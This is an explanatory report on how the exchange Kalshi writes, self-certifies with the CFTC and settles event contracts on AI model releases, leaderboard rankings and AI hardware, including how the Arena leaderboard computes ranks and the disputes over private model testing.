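# How Kalshi writes, certifies and settles contracts on AI and technology

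## How a contract is drafted and certified

Kalshi is a US exchange where people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum to one side if a stated event happens and to the other if it does not. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures and swaps, has registered Kalshi as a designated contract market, which lets it offer these contracts to the general public. Kalshi's markets range from elections and sport to shipping traffic. Some concern technology, such as whether a company will release an AI model by a certain date or how far one company's best model will lead another's in a public ranking.

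US exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, then 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice asking for public comment. Traders could bet on even more questions than that, because one certified contract can cover many markets.

Each Kalshi contract pays a fixed $1 to the winning side. Suppose a contract on whether a company will release a model by 30 June trades at 30 cents. A buyer of 100 "Yes" contracts pays $30, and the trader on the other side pays $70 for 100 "No" contracts. If the company releases the model in time, the Yes holder receives $100, a gain of $70 before fees. If it does not, the No holder receives the $100 and the Yes holder loses $30. Prices move in one-cent steps between $0.01 and $0.99, and either trader can sell before the contract ends. People often read a price of 30 cents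 as a 30% chance of the event. Kalshi defines the event in a document that it files with the CFTC before trading starts.

### The GPT-4.5 filing

On 22 January 2024, Kalshi filed one of its early AI contracts, *Will GPT-4.5 be released by &lt;date&gt;?*, which concerns an OpenAI model. The filing has four public parts.

In the cover letter, Kalshi notifies the CFTC that it is self-certifying the contract and lists the contract's one blank, the target date. Each date that Kalshi fills in creates a separate market, or strike. The second part is a "concise explanation and analysis". It covers the subject in a few sentences, which say that AI progress has been accelerating and that OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The rest consists of general trading terms that recur almost word for word in Kalshi's other filings. They include a $25,000 cap on what one member can lose,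 which at 30 cents a contract allows a position of about 83,000 contracts. On legal compliance, Kalshi wrote only that after "careful analysis" it had found that the contract met its own vetting framework. In the third part, a single page, Kalshi's head of markets certifies that the contract complies with the law and that the public parts of the filing are on Kalshi's website.

The contract proper is Appendix A. These are the clauses that decide who gets paid:

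| Clause | Its function | In the GPT-4.5 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying | The facts on which the contract rests | OpenAI's press releases and communications between listing and the target date |
| Source Agency | The body whose statements decide the outcome | OpenAI |
| Payout Criterion | The outcomes that count as Yes | OpenAI has released a model named GPT-4.5, or an equivalent successor to GPT-4, by the date |
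| Expiration | When Kalshi reads off the result | 10:00 a.m. Eastern time after a qualifying release or the release of GPT-5, and at the latest one week after the target date |
| Expiration Value | The result itself | What the Source Agency shows for the Underlying at that moment |
| Contingencies | What happens in case of doubt | Kalshi may start a review of the outcome "at its sole discretion" |

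Payment occurs no later than the day after expiration, unless a review is under way. The web address for OpenAI's statements is provided for traders' convenience and is not part of the binding terms, but the choice of OpenAI as Source Agency is. Kalshi would have to file an amendment with the CFTC to change that choice.

Some of the wording for the GPT-4.5 contract fits an economic statistic better than a product launch. Kalshi planned to list the contract "on an annual basis", although OpenAI could release GPT-4.5 only once, and the expiration clause refers to the release of "the data for all of" the target date. Kalshi seems to have adapted a standard form. Most of the wording specific to this contract is in the Payout Criterion, including the rule that a beta version counts as a release.

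Three other appendices are confidential. Appendix B contains "further considerations", Appendix C concerns the Source Agency, and Appendix D concerns compliance with the core principles, the standards that federal law sets for exchanges. One of those principles bars an exchange from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. That principle is relevant here because OpenAI both decides whether the event happens and reports it. Kalshi presumably addressed this in Appendices C and D, but the public cannot read its reasoning.

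The content of an Appendix B is easier to guess, because one is on the CFTC's website despite being marked confidential. In its *Appendix B (Confidential)* for a contract on a Kanye West album, Kalshi argued that record labels, streaming platforms, social media influencers and others whose income depends on the release date could use the contract to hedge. That argument supports the contract's usefulness but has no bearing on whether the source is reliable.

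### Self-certification, step by step

Kalshi filed the GPT-4.5 contract under CFTC Regulation 40.2, which lets an exchange list a product on its own declaration that the product is lawful. The text in force on 11 August 2026, which the government's online code of regulations carries as the eCFR's *Listing products for trading by certification*, obliges an exchange to file electronically:

- the contract's terms and conditions, the intended listing date and some standard product information;
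- a certification that the contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's regulations;
- a "concise explanation and analysis that is complete" as to the terms, the underlying commodity and legal compliance, with supporting documents or citations;
- a certification that the exchange has posted a notice and a copy of the filing on its website, with any confidential parts blacked out;
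- a request for confidential treatment, if it wants one.

The CFTC must receive the filing by the open of business on the business day before listing. *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (CFTC, 2024), the agency's last general revision of these rules, gives the example of a filing that arrives before 8:15 a.m. on one business day, which permits trading from 8:15 a.m. on the next. Kalshi dated one AI filing Friday, 1 November 2024, and set the first listing for Monday, 4 November, the next business day.

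The agency makes no decision within that day, so it has no deadline to meet. Its staff may ask the exchange for more evidence before listing or at any time afterwards. Under Regulation 40.2, the Commission may also stay the listing, but only while it is pursuing the exchange for a false certification or while a petition to change the contract's terms is pending. The commissioners cannot delegate that decision to staff.

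Under a separate power, the Commission can prohibit contracts on certain sensitive activities as contrary to the public interest. In June 2023 it used this procedure to open a 90-day review, with 30 days for public comment, of Kalshi's already certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. Mersinger (2023) dissented in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Commencement of 90-Day Review*.

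Certification is therefore different from approval, which an exchange can seek under Regulation 40.3 by asking the CFTC to rule on a contract in advance. Exchanges seldom do this. They have the same legal duties on either route, but a certified contract may not have been checked by anyone outside the exchange. In the litigation with US states over sports contracts, Ryan Nelson, an appeals court judge, took a sceptical view of the process, telling a lawyer for the brokerage Robinhood, "It's self-certification. You can put up anything you want."

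### From single events to templates

Kalshi's first AI filings each covered one question, with a blank for the date. Kalshi's *Will Congress pass legislation limiting large language models by &lt;date&gt;?* (2024), filed in April, lists the Library of Congress as the Source Agency. Kalshi's *Chinese LLM competitiveness* (2024), filed in May, lists LMSYS, which runs a leaderboard that ranks AI models by people's votes. In December, Kalshi still devoted a whole filing to one narrow question, *Will existential AI risk be mentioned at a White House briefing meeting* (2024).

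Kalshi's *OpenAI vs. Google* (2024), filed on 1 November, concerns the gap in rating points between the two companies' best models on the LMSYS leaderboard. It has blanks for the size of the gap, the date, and whether the gap must be above, below or between the stated values. The size can be any whole number from 0 to 10,000, so "above" and "below" alone give more than 20,000 possible strikes for a single date. Kalshi filed the contract under "Political Decision", although it had put the Chinese-model contract, which uses the same leaderboard, under "Science/Technology". A search of the filings by category for AI contracts would therefore have missed this one.

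Even so, every strike under that filing uses the same source and calculation. Kalshi's later general contract on model releases has blanks for the organisation, the model and the date, so the Source Agency changes with the company in the first blank. Kalshi also used blanks in *Will &lt;company&gt; confirm an IPO before &lt;date&gt;?* (2025), which can cover any firm that might go public. In November 2025 it filed *Will &lt;political and economic outcomes&gt; occur in &lt;events&gt;?*, whose title has almost no fixed words.

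In the spring of 2026, Kalshi stretched such a filing to cover a subject far from its examples. In *Strait And Wide*, O'Boyle (2026) traced Kalshi's markets on ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had closed in early March, to a filing from January. That filing covered contracts on whether a "political stat" would be above, below or equal to some value in some period. Its examples were election results, approval ratings and the progress of legislation, and nothing in it concerned trade or armed conflict. By 20 April, the market on when traffic would return to normal had drawn $4.5 million in volume, and Kalshi had never sent the CFTC a filing about shipping.

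O'Boyle found no reason to think that Kalshi had written the January filing for this use. The CFTC might well have accepted a specific filing too, since in April it let a rival exchange, ForecastEx, list a Hormuz contract under one. The case is still troubling because war is one of the sensitive activities that can prompt a public-interest review, and the agency had no filing that would have led it to consider one.

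A template, such as a weather contract with blanks for city and temperature, saves an exchange from making hundreds of filings that differ in two words, and saves the CFTC's staff from reading them. The agency has shown some sympathy for reducing filings. When the exchange operator ICE asked for a way to cover several new contracts in one filing, the CFTC answered in 2024 that the limit of one contract per filing was technical and not a legal requirement. Templates mostly save drafting work rather than speeding up launches, since a new filing delays a market by only one business day.

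Filings that leave terms blank make contracts harder to check. The CFTC receives new filings but not new strikes added under an old one, and O'Boyle pointed out that a short-staffed agency would have to find those itself. Traders also have less to examine before the market opens, because these filings lack the named source and the sketch of the subject that a specific filing provides. O'Boyle also wrote that the CFTC can revoke a self-certification whenever it wants, but that may overstate the agency's power, since Regulation 40.2 allows a stay only on narrow grounds.

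### The CFTC's answer

Exchanges already had to file a "complete" explanation when certifying a contract, under a rule revision that took effect on 9 December 2024. CFTC staff had noticed certifications with too little information about the underlying commodity, particularly for new commodities such as rare earth metals. Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, welcomed the change, as did two trade associations. The venture capital firm a16z asked how an explanation could be both complete and concise. The exchange operator Cboe feared that officials would apply the word rigidly. Coinbase, which also runs an exchange, objected that the law leaves it to exchanges to judge a contract before certification and that the new standard would shift that burden.

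In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Amendments to Part 40*, Mersinger (2024) called the standard "vague and amorphous" and expected the CFTC to use it for unreasonable stays and requests for information. She also asked why the agency was amending the rule if, as it insisted, the amendment did not widen what exchanges had to explain.

Judging by Kalshi's filings, her fear did not come true in the first year or so. The "political and economic outcomes" and "political stat" templates both came after the new standard took effect, and Kalshi listed markets under the second without filing separately for each subject. The standard was also an odd fit for events, because the CFTC had not explained what a complete description of an event would look like, whereas the underlying commodity is clear for a metal or a cryptocurrency.

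The CFTC's staff began to do so in 2026. On 12 March they sent Letter 26-08 to all designated contract markets. According to Regulatory Oversight (2026), a law firm's blog, the letter created no new rules and restated existing duties on manipulation, surveillance and customer protection. According to *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the letter also says that exchanges drafting contracts should avoid overly broad specifications, explain how settlement works for the different versions of a contract, and identify specific data sources, with an assessment of how reliable, objective and resistant to manipulation each one is.

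In Letter 26-22, of 24 July, staff told exchanges more bluntly not to submit broad template certifications at all. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported staff's reason, which was that such filings keep them from judging whether an exchange has properly evaluated the data sources and settlement method of each contract it means to list. According to the fullest public summary, by the law firm Lowenstein (2026), an exchange can still ask for approval of a series of related contracts under Regulation 40.3 or certify the series as a class under Regulation 40.2(d).

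With class certification, the exchange does not have to file the terms or the explanation again. But every contract in the class must use the same pricing source, formula, procedure and method as a specific contract that the exchange has already certified or had approved. It must also involve the same currency and belong to a category called "excluded commodities", which includes events that have economic consequences and are beyond the control of the contract's parties.

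### The model-release template under letter 26-22

Kalshi's general model-release contract seems to fail this test. A market on an OpenAI release depends on OpenAI's announcements and a market on a Google release depends on Google's, so the source is not identical across the series. The regulation requires an identical source as well as an identical method, so Kalshi probably could not satisfy it by arguing that it always consults the announcements of whichever company fills the blank. According to Lowenstein, staff illustrated the requirement with contracts on the FIFA World Cup and on Major League Soccer, which suggests that contracts on the same kind of question about two different organisers do not form a class.

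One reason for the strictness is that staff want to assess the risk of manipulation separately for each source. AI companies differ in how they announce products and in who knows a release date beforehand. Kalshi would have had to file an amendment to replace OpenAI as Source Agency under the GPT-4.5 filing, but under the general template it can switch from one company's statements to another's by filling in a blank.

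Kalshi could comply without much difficulty by certifying one full contract for each company and then listing that company's later models and dates as a class. The leaderboard contract on OpenAI and Google is already closer to complying because all its strikes use the same ranking and the same subtraction, but Kalshi would still need a specific first contract to base the class on. A contract such as the one on GPT-4.5, in which only the date varies, would be the easiest to bring into compliance.

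The letter is only staff advice. If an exchange doesn't follow it, staff may recommend a stay, or the exchange may have to withdraw its filing and resubmit the contracts one by one. Class certification is also open only to swaps, and exchanges can list some event contracts as futures instead. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the agency published a proposal on 9 October 2026 on which event contracts count as swaps.

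### Public-interest reviews after December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC adopted a final rule on the contracts it may prohibit. The statute lists terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, and lets the CFTC add similar activities by rule. In 2024 the CFTC proposed to treat every contract involving a listed activity as contrary to the public interest. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026. In June, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed a case-by-case test and included a definition of "gaming".

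*The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, describes two steps in the final version of the rule. The Commission first decides whether the contract "involves" a listed activity, which it does only if something that occurs in that activity determines the settlement. If it does, the Commission then weighs whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register. Two separate measures date from the same fortnight. A final rule of 23 November covers how exchanges report trading data (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026), and a proposal of 3 December covers advertising and other protections for retail customers.

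Ordinary technology contracts fall outside the December rule. The launch of a model, a place on a leaderboard and a company's announcement of artificial general intelligence are not listed activities, and a ranking of chatbots would count as "gaming" only under a very wide reading of the word. But a contract that paid out if an AI company committed a crime, or if an army used a certain system in an attack, would settle on a listed activity and could go to the second step. A contract on whether Congress will restrict language models would not, because passing a law is lawful even if the law bans something.

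The Hormuz markets would probably pass the same test because, although war closed the strait, the contracts settle on a count of ships. But the Commission can apply the test only to a contract it knows about. For a strike listed under a broad template, that again depends on someone at the agency noticing the market after it opens.

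## Who reports the outcome: leaderboards, companies and the press

CFTC staff want exchanges to judge each data source separately, which makes sense for Kalshi's technology contracts because their sources have different strengths and weaknesses. Kalshi settles some of these contracts using a public leaderboard, where anyone can look up the result at a fixed hour, and others using an AI company's own announcements. The company knows whether it has released a product, but it also chooses the release date. Kalshi also uses newspapers, which are independent of the companies but can be late or contradict one another.

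### How the Arena leaderboard turns votes into ranks

Kalshi mostly uses the Arena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena, for contracts on which AI model is best. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the system, a visitor to the website types in a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model because a simple win rate would overrate models that faced weak opponents. This statistical method gives each AI model a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts how often one model beats the other. If the strengths are a and b, the first model wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a five-point lead should win only about 50.7%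 of its decisive contests with the runner-up. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the leaderboard, switched to this method from the Elo rating system because it gave more stable scores, according to its blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Kalshi's later contracts still refer to "Elo".

Because the votes are a sample, every score has a confidence interval. Rank (UB), where UB stands for "upper bound", accounts for this uncertainty. A model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models whose lower confidence bound is above its upper bound, so several models can share a rank. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of the table from 25 June 2025, shows at least four models sharing third place, with scores from 1422 to 1428.

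Voters tend to prefer long and neatly formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced "style control" in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* to correct for this. They added terms to the regression for differences in answer length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists, so that the regression attributes part of a win to style and not to the model. Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The regression cannot fully separate style from quality, because a longer answer may also be a better one, for instance when it explains its reasoning.

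The label on the website's "Remove Style Control" switch is easy to misread. The switch removes the correction for style, so the scores again include the advantage of long, well-formatted answers.

### Four leaderboard contracts

Kalshi has used several rules for turning a leaderboard into a payout. *TOPMODEL* depends on whether a particular model will rank first on Arena, *TOPAI* on whether a particular organisation will have the first-ranked model, and *AISPIKE* on whether an Arena score will reach a threshold. *CODINGMODEL* uses LiveBench as its source, a benchmark that scores models on questions with checkable answers rather than by votes.

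| Contract | What counts as Yes | Time of the check (Eastern) | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPMODEL | The model is first by Rank (UB) | 10:00 a.m. on one date | Higher score wins, then more votes, then earlier release |
| TOPAI | The organisation has the first-ranked model on any day before the deadline | 10:00 a.m. daily | A tie does not count as Yes |
| AISPIKE | A model, or any model in a stated group, scores at least a certain number | 10:00 a.m. daily | Irrelevant |
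| CODINGMODEL | The company has the highest Coding Average | 10:00 a.m. on one date | Tied companies share the $1 |

Suppose that three companies each have one model on Arena, with these scores at 10:00 a.m.:

| Model | Score | Confidence interval | Models whose lower bound is above its upper bound | Rank (UB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 ±6 | 1494 to 1506 | None | 1 |
| B | 1495 ±5 | 1490 to 1500 | None | 1 |
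| C | 1480 ±5 | 1475 to 1485 | A and B | 3 |

TOPMODEL pays on A, because A has a higher score than B. TOPAI pays on neither company that day, though either could still win on a later day before the deadline. An AISPIKE contract on A with a threshold of 1500 pays, even though much of A's interval lies below 1500. CODINGMODEL does not use intervals, so only equal averages count as a tie. If two companies tied, Yes holders on each would receive 50 cents. In a three-way tie, Yes holders would receive 33 cents and No holders 67 cents.

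If A and B belonged to the same company, TOPAI would probably pay. In March 2024, two versions of GPT-4 shared first place with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and Kalshi clarified the rules of a year-end market that had the same tie clause. Under the clarification, a tie between two OpenAI models would pay on OpenAI, but a tie between OpenAI and Anthropic would pay on neither. *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, a question on a play-money forecasting site, reproduces the clarification.

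In TOPMODEL, the first tie-break makes Rank (UB) redundant, so the contract pays on the highest score, however small the lead. The model with the highest score always has a Rank (UB) of 1, because no other model's lower bound can exceed its upper bound, and it then wins any tie on score. In TOPAI, the intervals can decide the outcome, because a rival whose interval overlaps with the leader's can block the payout. A new model with few votes does this more easily because its interval is wide.

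### When the leaderboard changes

LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, gave the leaderboard a separate website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and continued to incubate other projects. The leaderboard's operator became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in early 2026.

Kalshi's wording did not keep up. TOPMODEL lists LMSYS as the Source Agency, although its non-binding instructions direct traders to the new website. It appears to be the contract in the CFTC's record *Will model type be the top-ranked large-language model before date?* (2025), which has a certification date of 5 February 2025, more than four months after the move. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that displays Kalshi markets, still gave LMSYS as the source for a 2026 market, Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*

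Read literally, these terms depend on an organisation that no longer publishes the ranking, though it is easy to tell which leaderboard Kalshi means. TOPMODEL's clause on name changes covers models but not sources. In a 2022 filing, Kalshi did provide for a new Source Agency after the start of trading, which it would announce on its website.

In November 2025 Arena also began ranking models strictly by score, with no ties, and added a "rank spread" column that shows the best and worst rank each model could have given the confidence intervals. Arena's help page of March 2026 lists the columns as Rank, Rank Spread, Score, Votes and Price. Rank (UB) is no longer listed, but traders can still find it as the best rank in the spread, which uses the same formula. In the example above, A and B would both have a spread of 1 to 2, but the Rank column would put A first and B second.

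This makes no difference for TOPMODEL, because A wins either way. In TOPAI, A's company wins if Kalshi reads the new Rank column, and no company wins if Kalshi applies the old formula. The rules Solflare displays for the 2026 company market don't mention a column or ties, so a trader would have to look up the filed terms and then guess how Kalshi will apply them.

Arena also changes its calculations while contracts are open. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a new weighting of votes in July 2025 widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties, which would have reduced the chance of a TOPAI payout. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats it had converted into contests. These chats tend to involve longer and harder questions, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly. Such a shift could push a model over an AISPIKE threshold without a new release.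 Kalshi's terms exclude only revisions made after expiration.

A contract's outcome can also depend on when Arena lists a model. Arena added GPT-6 Astra to its web-development leaderboard on 5 September 2026 but to its text leaderboard only on 11 September. A contract on first place in the text ranking that expired between those dates could not have paid out on the model. Arena's website can also differ from its published data. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user called andreferretti pointed out that a Gemini model in the website's top ten was missing from the dataset, and an Arena employee then updated the dataset by hand.

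### Kalshi's current top-model markets

Kalshi still uses Rank (UB) in its market on the top model of December 2026, according to the trade site DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Kalshi will check the text leaderboard at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December, with style control removed, and apply the three tie-breaks from TOPMODEL. The same rules appear in Solflare's *What will be the top AI model this month?* for February and in Robinhood's *Best AI this week* for a June market. Robinhood is a brokerage that offers contracts from Kalshi and other exchanges.

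The instruction on style control matters because Arena's default view has the correction switched on, so someone who opens the leaderboard sees a different ranking from the one Kalshi uses. The rules of a similar market from March 2026, Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of March?*, describe that default, and it was still in place in October, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. In Cherry AI's table from June 2025, the four models that shared third place by Rank (UB) ranked second, third, sixth and seventh with style control.

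Rounding could affect the outcome of a close race. The rival exchange Polymarket says it will use unrounded scores to separate tied models. Kalshi's tie-breaks refer only to the "Arena Score", so if two models both show 1500, Kalshi might break the tie by number of votes even though Arena ranks one of them higher. Polymarket also excludes models marked "AutoEval", while DeFi Rate's summary of the Kalshi rules has no such exclusion. Arena introduced AutoEvals in July 2026, using software trained on users' past preferences to rank models, according to its *Product Changelog*.

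Each of Kalshi's monthly contracts covers a single model, and sometimes the winner is not among the models listed. In July, September and October 2026, every listed contract settled at No. Traders had exchanged about $1.7 million in the July contracts. DeFi Rate reports that Anthropic won Polymarket's company-level market that month, but a Kalshi trader who had bought Yes on every listed Claude model would have lost on all of them. The prices of the Claude contracts therefore do not add up to the chance that Anthropic will lead.

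### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

AI companies can test models on Arena before release, which can affect who comes first. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data covering two million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. For January to March 2025, the team found 27 anonymous models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A company could test many variants privately and publish only the one with the best score.

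That raises scores even if the variants are equally good. Each measured score is partly luck, and the highest of several probably had more luck than average. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

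LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise, and that the paper's simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimated that a company gains about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and that the advantage shrinks as new votes come in after release. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit variants.

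LMArena is probably right that the simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. But the overlap between intervals matters little to traders, because TOPMODEL pays on the highest score regardless of the margin of error. Even 11 points can matter, since that was the gap on 24 November 2026 between the top two models on the text leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

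A separate dispute was over whether the public could use the model that Arena had ranked. Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version to Arena and promised to tighten their policy.

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score for a model just before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and to keep the model available for at least 30 days. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, and it now keeps a public list of retired models. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results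 only with the company. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and capping the number of variants, for instance at three at a time, but Arena has done neither.

Kalshi's top-model rules make no exception for preliminary scores, so a market that closes soon after a launch could settle on one. Arena also does business with some of the companies it ranks. LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers in September 2025 and announced $150 million in new funding in January 2026. Its business depends on a reputation for neutrality, which limits the temptation to favour a customer, but Kalshi does not address the conflict of interest in its public terms.

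### Companies as their own source

In Kalshi's general model-release contract, the company that may release the model is also the only Source Agency. This works well for an ordinary launch because the company's announcement is first-hand and dated, and traders can read it as soon as Kalshi can.

The company that reports the outcome also controls the event. It can bring a launch forward, delay it by a week or choose a name that makes the outcome unclear. CFTC staff have expressed concern about contracts that depend on one person or a small group, because those people can change the result or learn it early. A release date fits that description closely, since a few executives may set it.

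The company has little reason to move a launch for a bet, but an employee might have reason to trade on the date. If a Yes contract costs 30 cents, the $25,000 cap allows a position that would gain about $58,000 before fees if the contract settles Yes. In several of Kalshi's recent contracts, the cap applies to each strike separately, so a trader could take similar positions on several dates.

Kalshi's main protection is two trading bans, which appear in the market rules on Robinhood's and Solflare's pages. Employees of a Source Agency may not trade on the contract, and neither may anyone who has "material, non-public information" about the Underlying. For a contract on an OpenAI release, the first ban covers every OpenAI employee, including those who don't know the date. The second would also cover an outside contractor or business partner who had learned the date.

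The bans fit leaderboard markets less well. In these markets, the Source Agency is the leaderboard's operator, so employees of OpenAI or Google may trade unless they have inside information. Some do have inside information, because Arena sends companies the results of private tests before the public sees them. The outdated name creates another gap. If the Source Agency is LMSYS, the employee ban, read literally, does not cover Arena's staff, who know more about the coming rankings than anyone else. The ban on inside information would still apply to them, but it is harder to enforce because Kalshi has to find out what a trader knew, rather than just who employs them.

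### Press reports

Newspapers can report what a company would rather keep quiet. Kalshi uses them alongside company statements, but the number of outlets varies greatly. Kalshi's *OAIHARDWARE* concerns the first device from OpenAI's collaboration with the designer Jony Ive. Its sources are OpenAI and its hardware unit io, Ive, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and ten news organisations:

- The New York Times, the Associated Press, Bloomberg News, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal;
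- TechCrunch, The Verge, Wired, Ars Technica and The Information.

The sources for Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract, on whether an AI company will pause development for safety reasons, are four AI companies (xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and only one newspaper, The New York Times.

The shorter list is a poor fit for the subject. A company might pause work on a model without announcing it, and an outside report would then be the only evidence. If Reuters reported the pause and The New York Times did not, Kalshi would have no basis under the terms for a Yes. A device launch needs outside reporting much less, because a company that wants to sell a product has to announce it. OAIHARDWARE also uses official announcements and marketing materials to determine the device's category, so the ten outlets serve mainly as a check.

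A long list has drawbacks too. News organisations often repeat one another's reporting, so ten articles may all rely on one anonymous source. A long list also makes a mistaken Yes more likely if a report from any one outlet is enough. Neither contract makes clear whether one report is enough. Both define the Expiration Value as what "the Source Agency" documents, in the singular, although each has several sources.

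The terms also do not rank the sources. If The Information reported that a company had paused training and the company denied it, AIPAUSE would not give either version priority. Kalshi could start a review or, if it could not determine the outcome, decide the payout under its Rulebook. A newspaper's correction or retraction could change the result only if it came before expiration, because both contracts disregard later revisions.

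## Defining release, pause and AGI

A reliable source is of little use if traders and Kalshi disagree about what it must report for a contract to pay out. The Payout Criterion is usually only a few sentences long. Most product launches clearly count as a "release", but some are debatable, and words like "pause" and "AGI" leave much more room for argument.

### Two definitions of "release"

Kalshi defined release broadly in its January 2024 terms for the GPT-4.5 market. Beta and test versions counted, as did versions only for paying users. The model did not need to be called GPT-4.5, as long as it followed GPT-4 much as GPT-3.5 had followed GPT-3. If OpenAI went straight to GPT-5, the market would settle at No.

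Kalshi's later general contract, *MODELRELEASE*, is narrower. It requires the company to release the model "to the public". A release to only some paying members counts, but a closed beta, which is a trial for invited users, does not. The release must also come "before" the target date, whereas the GPT-4.5 terms say "by", so a launch on 30 June would meet a 30 June target only under the GPT-4.5 terms.

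The table applies both definitions to three OpenAI launches and to a change of name.

| Form of launch | Example | GPT-4.5 terms | MODELRELEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research preview for paying users | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Counts | Counts |
| Developers' interface (API) only | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Counts | Probably counts |
| Trial for selected users | GPT-3, June 2020 | Counts | Does not count |
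| Release under a new name | "Orion", released as GPT-4.5 | Counts if it is a half-step successor | Unclear |

OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". At first only developers on paid plans and subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. The launch clearly meets the 2024 terms, and it would also meet MODELRELEASE, because anyone could buy the Pro plan. The "research preview" label makes no difference, since OpenAI had also used it in 2022 for ChatGPT, which was open to everyone.

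GPT-4.1 was at first available only through the API, which lets programmers build the model into their own software. MODELRELEASE does not mention APIs, so it is unclear whether this counts as a public release under the contract. Anyone could open a paid developer account, which supports counting it, but "paid members" describes subscribers better than developers who pay by use.

The two definitions differ most on limited trials. Kalshi's GPT-4.5 filing gives June 2020 as the release date of GPT-3, but at that time OpenAI had only opened a private beta with a waiting list. Under MODELRELEASE, GPT-3 would not have counted as released until OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, about 17 months later.

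A company might also sell a new model to 50 chosen business customers. This resembles a closed beta but is also a release to some paying members, and MODELRELEASE does not specify which rule takes precedence. One reading of "to the public" is that a stranger could get access by paying. By that test, the sale to 50 chosen customers would not count, but an offer to every subscriber on an expensive plan would. The company's own description would still matter a great deal, because the company is the only Source Agency.

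A contract can also be ambiguous if a model is released under a new name. Shortly before the launch of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had called the model Orion internally. If Kalshi had listed a MODELRELEASE strike on "Orion", Yes holders could have argued that OpenAI had released that model, and No holders that it had released nothing called Orion. MODELRELEASE has no clause on renamed models, although Kalshi included one in its TOPMODEL leaderboard contract.

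The GPT-4.5 terms allow for a different name, but they rely on a vague comparison to GPT-3.5. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, nine months before GPT-4.5. Like GPT-3.5, it was an improved model that came between two whole-numbered ones, but unlike GPT-3.5, it kept its predecessor's number. Kalshi did not specify whether the likeness had to be in the name, the size of the improvement or the place in the sequence. The name seems the safest guide, because the clause appears beside a reference to "GPT-4.5", but a trader who had bought Yes for 2024 would have had a reasonable case that GPT-4o qualified.

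### OpenAI's device: announced or released

Kalshi's OAIHARDWARE contract covers the first device from OpenAI and the designer Jony Ive. Its Underlying is the category of the first product "publicly released" before the deadline, but its Payout Criterion refers to the first product "publicly announced".

Consumer electronics companies often announce a product months before they sell it. Suppose OpenAI announces a pair of earbuds in November, the contract's deadline is 31 December, and the earbuds go on sale in March. The earbuds strike pays under the Payout Criterion, but nothing pays under the Underlying because there is no product to categorise. The order of products could also differ if OpenAI announced earbuds first but a smart speaker went on sale first.

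The contract should probably settle on a device's announcement rather than its sale. The Payout Criterion determines the payout, and under it every strike settles at No if OpenAI announces no device before expiration. That rule would make little sense if settlement required a sale. But the Payout Criterion's wording is inconsistent, because another sentence in it covers devices "announced or released simultaneously".

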